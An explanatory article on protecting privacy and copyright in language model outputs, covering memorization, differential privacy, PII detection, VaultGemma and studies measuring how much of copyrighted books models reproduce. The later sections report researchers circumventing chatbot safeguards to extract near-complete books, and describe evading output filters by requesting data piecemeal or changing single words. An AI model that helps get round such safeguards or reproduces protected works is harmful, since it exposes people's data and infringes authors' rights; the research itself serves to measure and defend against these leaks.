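# Protecting privacy and copyright in language model outputs, including text watermarking

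## What needs protecting, and what the 2024 survey proposed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of books, web pages and other documents, which usually include copyrighted works and information about real people. The model can reproduce some of this material in its output. A separate problem is that people can also mistake the model's own prose for human writing. Researchers have proposed several protections: training methods that limit how much any one record can influence the model, filters that check text before the user sees it, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in word choice that a detector with the key can find.

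The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, June 2024) brings these protections together in one short section headed "Privacy (Copyright)". The section covers three tasks that need different tests of success, and the differences depend on how a model stores and reproduces text.

### Memorization and extraction

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token in the document, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual token more probable. Given any text, the trained model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

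This picking is called sampling, and it follows rules that a developer can change. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out, the software can sample from the whole vocabulary or only from the *k* most probable tokens. It can also take the most probable token every time, in which case the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Under any of these rules the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

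P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model has memorized a particular piece of training text when that text is stored in its weights. The sign of memorization is that the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting a model to output memorized text, word for word or nearly so.

A model can memorize text that nobody can extract from it. If a model trained on a novel gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and comes out in roughly three attempts out of five. If each token's probability is 0.3, the passage's probability falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and nobody could sample long enough to see it. Yet 0.3 per token may still be far higher than the model would give for a similar novel it was never trained on. Cooper and colleagues measured this baseline for Llama 3.1 70B,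 a model that Meta released openly. Depending on the book, a 50-token passage needed a probability above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ to count as evidence of memorization. The passage in the second example would exceed the lowest of these thresholds but never appear in an output. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that the model has demonstrably memorized and will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

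The opposite mistake is to treat every match with the training data as extraction. A model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues also used a published method that searches for short prompts that trigger a chosen sentence, and got Llama 2 13B to reproduce a remark that Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. Short passages are especially misleading. On Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it. An assessor therefore needs to compare the model's performance on similar unseen text before calling a match a leak.

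A leak also does not require an attacker. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), use "regurgitation" for any exact or near-exact copy that a model generates, whatever the user intended. They add that the design of the surrounding system affects whether memorized text reaches the user, since a developer can place filters between the two. Protection can therefore act on the weights, by reducing what the model memorizes, or on the output, by blocking memorized text.

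### Facts, expression and origin

Privacy concerns facts, however they are worded. Personal data is information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one. If a training document contains the invented sentence "Anna Keller lives at 12 Mill Lane, Ashford", and a model writes that the Keller house is number 12 on Mill Lane in Ashford, the model has disclosed her address even though its sentence is new.

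Many measurements of extraction would miss this. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that attackers can extract people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but warns that a measure requiring an exact match overlooks imperfect repetitions and so gives the false impression that nothing can be extracted. One remedy, described in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), is to count the edits that separate the output from the original, divide by length and treat any result below a chosen threshold as a match. This catches small changes of wording but would still miss a thorough paraphrase of an address, because it compares only strings of text.

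Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the underlying facts and ideas. A summary of a novel in fresh words may be lawful where a lightly altered chapter is not. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, so infringement does not require an identical copy, and rewording lowers the risk without removing it. Even an exact copy can be lawful if the work is out of copyright or the use counts as fair. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by researchers at Tel Aviv University and the Technion, therefore recommends that experimenters keep proof of memorization, a technical property, separate from proof of copying, a legal one.

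Courts have also begun to consider whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics. An English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion the same year. US courts had not yet addressed the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in July 2026. They think courts applying current law will probably find that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, the passage with a probability of 7 × 10⁻²⁷ would probably not count as a copy. If a model does contain a copy, making the model or downloading its weights to another server could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the work.

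A watermark in a model's output lets someone with the key establish later that a particular model probably produced the text. This can matter a great deal to a teacher or a publisher, and it may help to trace a harmful text afterwards. But the watermark does not prevent privacy leaks or copyright infringement. If a chatbot prints a stranger's telephone number or reproduces a song lyric, the number is still exposed and the lyric is still copied, whether or not the output is watermarked.

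### What Dong and colleagues recommended

The survey is about guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and then block or change them. Dong and colleagues discuss eight properties, including privacy, toxicity and fairness. In their comparison of six guardrail tools, only Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails has a tick for privacy, and there is no separate row for copyright.

The survey section covers the law in one sentence, which names the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) as sources of strict standards for sharing and retaining data. It does not explain what any of these laws requires of a model's output, and it names no copyright statute.

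The survey then lists technical defenses. Most use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one training record can change what a model is likely to output, and the survey calls language models tuned this way a leading approach. Three of the listed methods do not offer this guarantee.

| Method on the survey's list | Differential privacy? | Result the survey gives |
|---|---|---|
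| Tuning large language models with differential privacy | Yes | None |
| Adjustments to DP-SGD, a standard private training algorithm | Yes | Unadjusted algorithm may perform poorly |
| Private model compression | Yes | 50% sparsity with nearly complete performance |
| Private rewriting of texts | Yes, in a "local" form | None |
| Fine-tuning with curated text and instructions | No | Effective, no figures |
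| "Silent Guardian", which alters a text to block its misuse by models | No | Efficient and robust, no figures |
| A learned prefix, added to each prompt to reduce extraction | No | None |
| Private tuning of prompts | Yes | None |
| An efficient algorithm for private fine-tuning | Yes | Close to non-private performance, no figures |
| Fine-tuning twice, with selective protection | Yes, for selected data | Better utility and privacy, no figures |

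The 50% is the only performance figure in the section, and it measures compression, as the share of the model's weights that are zero. Dong and colleagues never report how often an attacker extracted personal data before and after a defense, or how strong a guarantee any of the private methods achieved. The list is useful for finding papers, but a developer could not use it to choose a method.

Dong and colleagues write that watermarks "can play a more critical role" in protecting privacy and copyright. Their example is a method that favors a randomized set of "green" tokens while the model writes, and they say anyone who knows the set can easily detect the watermark. They do not discuss what happens when a person edits the text or another model paraphrases it. They do cite a paper on a watermark designed to survive rewording, but in a different section, to support the general remark that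 defenses against deliberate disruption are still under investigation.

The same paragraph covers two different uses of watermarking. It begins with models marking their own output, then moves to people marking their own documents under a proposed agreement that developers will leave marked documents out of training. Only the second use might keep private or copyrighted text out of a model, and it depends on developers checking for the mark and honoring it. Dong and colleagues also want developers to let users verify whether a marked text is in the training data, and to provide unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They do not report testing this arrangement.

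The operational advice is more conventional. For applications already in use, Dong and colleagues recommend:

- testing for privacy risks and continuous monitoring
- blocklists, allowlists and suppression lists
- human review of sensitive outputs, with a channel for users to report violations
- regular retraining, and the option of returning to an earlier safe version

For applications still in development, the 2024 survey also recommends assessing risk at the design stage, limiting the system's access to sensitive data, setting strict rules for staff, and removing personal data before training, which it calls critical. Most of this is sensible, though the survey gives no error rate or cost for any of it. Its one worked example is NeMo Guardrails, which can restrict an application to approved third-party software. This may prevent the application from sending data to the wrong place, but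 it doesn't stop the model from printing an address it has memorized. The advice includes no specific check for copied books, articles or lyrics.

### From position paper to journal article

The section's origins explain some of its weaknesses. Much of it comes from the discussion of "Privacy and Copyright" in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a position paper by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They labelled their watermark proposal "Our Perspective" and wrote that watermarks could play a "more important role". The survey strengthened "important" to "critical" and dropped the label, so the opinion now appears unmarked in a literature review.

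The survey also gives weaker support than the position paper for the claim that models release personal data. The position paper cited five works on privacy. The survey replaces them with a study of automated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), which its own table of attacks lists under harmful content.

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* on 17 October 2025, makes no substantive changes to the privacy section, but two additions elsewhere are relevant to it. According to a new passage on benchmarks, there is no standard test for guardrails, and evaluating privacy requires an analysis of information leakage, which the privacy section lacks. The section on legality now includes a theoretical result about filters that judge text by its meaning: no general algorithm can decide,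 for every possible input, whether the output complies with all legal and ethical standards. Both versions also describe an attack that assembles forbidden content from harmless pieces requested in separate conversations. For example, a user might get a street name in one conversation and a house number in another. The paper does not connect the theoretical result or this attack with the blocklists it recommends for privacy.

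The survey's most concrete finding about personal data is in its chapter on attacks, where Dong and colleagues report that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on just ten examples containing personal data markedly increased the model's tendency to reveal such data. They do not return to this finding in the closing discussion of challenges. There they mention privacy only in a list of requirements that can conflict, pairing it once with fairness and once with robustness, and they never mention copyright.

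## Limiting leaks of personal data

Developers can remove personal data before training, as Dong and colleagues recommend, and researchers have since measured how much the removal tools miss. Differential privacy can limit the effect of the missed data during training, but it considerably reduces the model's quality. Data that reaches the model later, in a prompt or a retrieved document, needs separate protection.

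### Cleaning the training data

A removal tool scans each document and deletes the personal data it finds or replaces it with a placeholder. Simple patterns can find data with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but finding names and places requires a trained model that uses context.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) estimates that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 280,000 phone numbers. A tool that found 99% of the email addresses would still miss about 126,000.

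Recall, the share of personal data that a detector finds, depends heavily on the text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists ten recent studies with recall between 86% and 99.6%. Detectors have done much worse in other tests. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test of four widely used detectors on 1,773 real documents annotated by hand. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, caught 97% of the documents that contained a Social Security number. Google's detector caught 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The annotators recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the four detectors could detect.

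Presidio does well on Social Security numbers because they have a fixed format, but it did very badly in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio's recall was 7% on the most sensitive items, which include criminal offences and dates of birth, while two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 74% and 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, and Claude found 84%. The figures for the most sensitive items are somewhat uncertain because human annotators often disagreed about which items belonged in that category.

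Detection tools also miss more personal data in informal writing. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared detection in tidy sentences with detection in run-on text, abbreviations, typos and mixed languages. Recall for locations fell from 73% to 46% with Presidio and from 94% to 47% with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. Qwen also labelled nearly half of the credit card numbers as Social Security numbers. The test counted these as misses, although a removal tool would still have deleted the numbers.

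Detectors also remove too much text. On transcripts of mathematics tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that about three quarters of what the detector Presidio flagged was harmless, because it misclassified mathematical notation as identifiers. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more personal data will usually remove more useful text as well.

Removing duplicates also helps, because each time a text recurs in training, the probability the model gives its tokens rises again. The probability of generating the whole passage is the product of these token probabilities, so a moderate rise in each can make the passage far more likely to appear. Take a ten-digit phone number in which each digit is one token. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.3, it produces the whole number about six times in a million attempts. At 0.9 per digit,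 it does so about one time in three.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this effect in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data, each between 1 and 50 times, then gave the model the words that came before each one and checked whether it produced the rest. Llama 3.2 1B completed 16% of the items planted five times, 64% of those planted ten times and 95% of those planted twenty times. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size, completed almost none of those planted ten times and 62% of those planted fifty times. A developer therefore cannot rely on one safe number of repeats for all models.

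Deleting duplicate documents reduces how often a piece of text appears in the training data, but only when the whole document is repeated. If ten different web pages give the same person's phone number, all ten pages remain in the data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the effect of a record without anyone having to recognize it as personal. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this definition:

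Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **M** is the training procedure. It includes random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.
- **D** and **D′** are two training sets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks.
- **S** is any set of possible results, for example all models that complete "Anna Keller's number is" correctly.
- **Pr** is the probability that training produces a result in S.
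- **ε** (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At zero, and with δ also zero, the record makes no difference at all.
- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer a value below one divided by the number of records.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of training sets and every S. It also applies to anything someone later computes from the model, including the text it generates.

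Suppose a model trained without Anna Keller's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her number. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding her record can raise that chance by a factor of at most e², to about 7.4 in a million, so an attacker would learn very little.

The guarantee weakens quickly if several records contain the number. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) states that a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. The table continues the example.

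| Records with the same secret | ε for the group | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | No limit |
| 10 | 20 | No limit |

At ten records the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying a probability of one in a million by that gives an upper limit of about 485, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

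A value of ε therefore means little unless the developer also states the protected unit, which is what counts as one record. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains this with taxi trips. If the unit is a trip, an observer cannot tell whether a passenger took a particular trip, but may be able to estimate how many they took. If the unit is a person, the observer cannot tell whether the passenger took any trips. In a language model's training data, the unit could be a passage, a document or everything one person wrote.

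A privacy guarantee for each author's messages still leaves a gap, because people write about each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can divide language data into units that match people's secrets. If five friends discuss Anna's illness in their messages, the guarantee does not give Anna the same protection it gives each author, and she may have written none of the messages.

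Actual leakage can be far lower than the bound. Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with private training at ε = 5. At that setting, an item that appears fifty times has a group ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee anything. Yet they extracted none of the planted items in 9,600 attempts across four models, and none when they sampled ten answers per item. They warn that stronger attacks might succeed. A result like this can give a developer some reassurance about the attacks tried, but it does not extend the guarantee.

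### How DP-SGD trains a model

DP-SGD, the algorithm that Abadi and colleagues introduced, changes ordinary training in a few places. One round works as follows.

1. **Compute each example's gradient.** The software draws a random batch of examples. For each one separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a change in each weight would change the model's error on that example.
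2. **Clip the gradient.** The developer sets a maximum length C. The software replaces each gradient g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. No example can now have more than a fixed influence.
3. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size. The noise is large enough to obscure whether any one example was in the batch.
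4. **Update the model.** The software moves the weights a small step in the direction that the noisy average indicates will reduce the error.
5. **Track the privacy spent.** Each round uses the data again and so weakens the guarantee. A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the cost and gives the final ε.

Better accounting of privacy loss can strengthen the proven guarantee without changing the model. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 training rounds that each use 1% of the data. With their noise setting and δ = 0.00001, their method gives a bound of ε ≈ 1.26, compared with ε ≈ 9.34 from the best earlier method.

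Clipping without noise is less demanding, but it gives no privacy guarantee and works unevenly. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, it reduced Llama's extraction rate for items repeated ten times from 64% to almost nothing, but the model still produced every item repeated fifty times. With Gemma 3, it raised the extraction rate for items repeated fifty times from 62% to 83%.

### What private training costs

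DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, while ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) identifies computing these per-example gradients as the slowest part of the algorithm. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping threshold C and the noise level, and that the method can amplify existing biases.

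The loss of quality is often the larger problem. The efficient private fine-tuning method on Dong and colleagues' 2024 list worked especially well on larger models. Noor and colleagues' 2026 results for small models are less encouraging. They tested the models on judging how one sentence relates to another, a task with three possible answers. At ε = 5, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 87% to 74% and Llama's from 79% to 47%. The accuracy of VaultGemma, discussed below, fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing.

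Private training also makes models less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Some were about AI products created after GPT-J's original training data ended. When the model wrote about these topics after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of its statements were correct. After private fine-tuning with ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly less than the 32.9% with no fine-tuning.

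Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to see how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. At ε = 13 or below, the model had learned none of them after 15 passes through the data, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. This is hard to avoid because DP-SGD cannot distinguish a private phone number from an equally rare useful fact, and its noise obscures both.

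### VaultGemma

Using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected, and that data makes up most of the text a model sees. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that used DP-SGD throughout its initial training. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 rounds on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 examples in each batch. Large batches reduce the effect of the noise because the software divides it by the number of examples.

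The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. A person whose address appears in only one document could therefore have a group ε as high as 14. At that value, the guarantee is too weak to limit the probability of a one-in-a-million event, as the table above shows.

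According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence. It can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. This is reasonable for the date of a battle, but it could expose a private person whose details have spread across many websites. Sinha and McKenna write that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

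The team compared VaultGemma with a non-private Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Benchmark (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

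Google says VaultGemma is as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy does not account for all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older training data and methods. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also compared it with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is twice the size. When the models wrote about recent science topics, 50% of Gemma 2's statements were correct, compared with 40% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2, which had probably never seen the articles on these topics, scored 39%.

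To test VaultGemma for memorization, the team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 with the original. They counted exact matches and those within a 10% edit distance. They detected neither kind of match for VaultGemma, whereas every earlier non-private Gemma model had a measurable rate. This is good evidence that VaultGemma doesn't copy long passages, but weaker evidence that it doesn't leak personal data, because a model could reveal a phone number without matching 50 tokens.

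VaultGemma's privacy guarantee also does not cover later training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy protection, it produced 46% of the items that appeared fifty times. Ramesh and colleagues (September 2026) and Noor and colleagues (November 2026) still used it as their example of private initial training.

### Selective differential privacy

Much of the loss in model quality from differential privacy comes from protecting text that isn't sensitive. In "My doctor's number is 555-0199", only the digits are sensitive. Selective differential privacy applies the guarantee only to the parts of a record that someone has marked as sensitive, so the model can learn the remaining words normally.

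"Just Fine-tune Twice", a method listed by Dong and colleagues, fine-tunes a model in two rounds. The developer first masks the sensitive parts of the data and fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, which teaches it the data's style and subject. The developer then fine-tunes it on the original text with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training to protect privacy. The model has less left to learn in the second round, so the noise reduces its performance less.

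The guarantee covers only text that is labeled as sensitive. If the detector misses a phone number, the model trains on it without protection in the first round. A detector with the 77% recall that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved on the most sensitive items would leave 23% of them unprotected. Some sensitive text is also hard to label. "She leaves early on Mondays for dialysis" contains no name or number, but colleagues would know who it was about. The method therefore suits only data in which the sensitive parts are easy to recognize, such as forms with fixed fields.

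### Prompts, retrieved documents and tools

Differential privacy in training limits what a model reveals about its training data, but it does not protect information in a prompt. If a user pastes a letter into VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and asks for the sender's address, the model can still copy the address from the letter.

A model can also reveal personal data that an application adds to its prompt. Many chatbots search a company's files and insert the best matches into the prompt before the model answers. An agent, a model that can operate other software, may look up a calendar or a customer account and receive the result as added text. A badly designed application could therefore show one customer's details to another, even if the model had memorized nothing.

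Researchers have also tried to apply differential privacy to prompts and document retrieval. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes software that randomizes the user's text so that different prompts could plausibly have led to the same altered version. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies it to the similarity scores that a search system uses to choose documents. In one of its tests, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that used retrieved documents answered 55% of questions correctly without this protection and 39% with ε = 1. At ε = 100, accuracy was between 52% and 55%, but a bound that loose guarantees practically no privacy.

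Filters are the more common defense. SurrogateShield, an input filter, replaces personal data in a prompt with invented substitutes, sends the altered prompt to the model, and restores the real values in the reply. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that no personal data reached the model unaltered in 1,124 test queries. If the queries were representative, the true leak rate is probably below 0.3%. The filter protects users' data from the company that runs the model, but it does not stop the wrong person from reading that data in the restored reply.

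An output filter must catch personal data without blocking too many harmless replies. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors on chatbot conversations at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.25%. All of them found more than 99% of email addresses. The paper's own detector found 99% of credit card numbers, while two competitors found 71% and 82%. These figures use the paper's own labelling rules, and other rules can give very different results. Its detector found 95% of driver's license numbers under those rules but only 60% under the dataset's original labels.

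These tests measure how well a detector finds personal data in existing text. They do not show what happens when a user tries to evade the filter, for instance by asking for a number one digit at a time. An agent can also send data out in an email or a web request that never appears in its reply to the user, so the filter has to examine every outgoing message.

A filter that recognizes an address also cannot determine whether the user is entitled to see it. For example, a customer who asks where their parcel is going needs the address, but a stranger should not get it. The application can check the user's permissions before retrieving a document, so that the model never receives text the user is not allowed to read.

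## Finding and blocking copied works

A filter can recognize a telephone number by its format, but a sentence from a copyrighted novel looks like any other sentence. To find copied text, an assessor has to compare a model's output with the original work and decide how long a match must be to count as copying. If the minimum is too short, ordinary phrases will count too.

### How researchers measure copying

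In the usual test for memorization, which Google ran on VaultGemma, the assessor gives the model 50 tokens from a work and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Researchers generally treat 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the shortest match that is good evidence of memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that longer matches are much less likely to be coincidental because each added word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued.

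In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, false matches were common at 10 tokens but almost vanished at 50. OLMo 2 32B completed 0.74% of the 50-token passages from its training data and 0.04% of comparable passages written later. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

Exact matching is too strict for a whole book, because one changed word ends the match. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact passages. The calculation has four steps:

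1. Find the runs of words that the output and the book share exactly, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words and divide by the length of the book.

Suppose a model reproduces one 600-word passage and one isolated 90-word passage from an 80,000-word novel. The shorter passage does not count, so near-verbatim recall is 600 / 80,000, or 0.75%. The measure is designed to undercount, and it can also miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

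### How much of a book comes out

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They started a new test of this kind every ten characters in each book, calculated the probability that the model would produce the exact continuation, and counted the continuation as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

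Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, reproduced only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages. But the amount varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and the researchers got it to output almost the whole book from the first few words. By contrast, no model had memorized more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. A result for one author's book is therefore not evidence about another's.

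The researchers checked their method on books published after the Llama models were trained, and on Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. The only matches were copyright notices and widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

Memorized text can be hard to extract. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to extract 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% with small differences.

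Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked each to continue. They circumvented the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but did not need to do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue the opening. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

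| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. Across the eleven copyrighted books the researchers tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, for example, came to about 3,200 words. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue its opening.

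Each row of the table reports a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than it produced. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

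### The dispute over "Alignment Whack-a-Mole"

The much-cited *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that copying is far more widespread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and generated 100 versions of each excerpt. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

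That figure is the share of a book's words that fall within any matching run of five or more words, pooled across all the generated versions. Cooper, who also worked on the book studies above, published a critique in September 2026 after people considering lawsuits asked him about the paper. He makes three main objections:

- **Length.** Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20–51% without a single matching passage longer than 20 words.
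- **Prompts.** Each summary is about half as long as the excerpt and follows its order, so it supplies names, events and distinctive words. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a matching phrase from scattered words.
- **Controls.** The researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorization.

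Cooper accepts that the long matches, of up to about 460 words, are real. He also finds it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal large amounts of memorized text. He objects to the coverage figure and to the claim that the output could replace the book. A user would need the book to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. He estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book.

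A later version of the paper includes the breakdown by match length that Cooper found missing, and it largely supports his first objection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, average coverage was 48.5%. Matches of five to nine words made up 77% of that coverage, and matches of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. These long matches therefore covered only about 3% of the average book, but they covered far more of some books, including 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

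The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books shared 0.9% of their words in runs of five or more, and text generated for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated one. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the average coverage of 48.5%. But this control used prompts describing a different book, so it cannot measure how much a summary of the right book gives away. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the longest match the model produced. This supports the evidence from long matches, which Cooper already accepts, but leaves his objection to the short ones largely unanswered.

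### Filters for copied text

An exact-match filter checks each run of, say, eight words the model writes against an index of protected works and stops the reply if it finds a match. Google has a filter of this general kind. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with the code "RECITATION", the title of the book and the position of the match. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered this filter but still recovered three quarters of a Harry Potter book from the same model.

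Small changes can defeat exact matching. Take an invented sentence from a protected novel:

> The ferry left at dawn with eleven passengers, two goats and a coffin that nobody had paid for.

Now suppose the model writes:

> The ferry left at dawn with twelve passengers, two goats and a coffin that no one had paid for.

Sixteen of the original eighteen words are unchanged, but the longest unbroken run is seven words, so the eight-word filter lets the sentence through. A filter that only catches runs of at least 37 words could miss a whole chapter if the model changed one word in every thirty. Models make such changes without being told to evade a filter. In a passage that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from *The Catcher in the Rye*, Grok 3 wrote "kick" where Salinger wrote "bang" and left most of the surrounding text intact. A filter can tolerate small gaps, as near-verbatim recall does, but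 it will still miss a close paraphrase.

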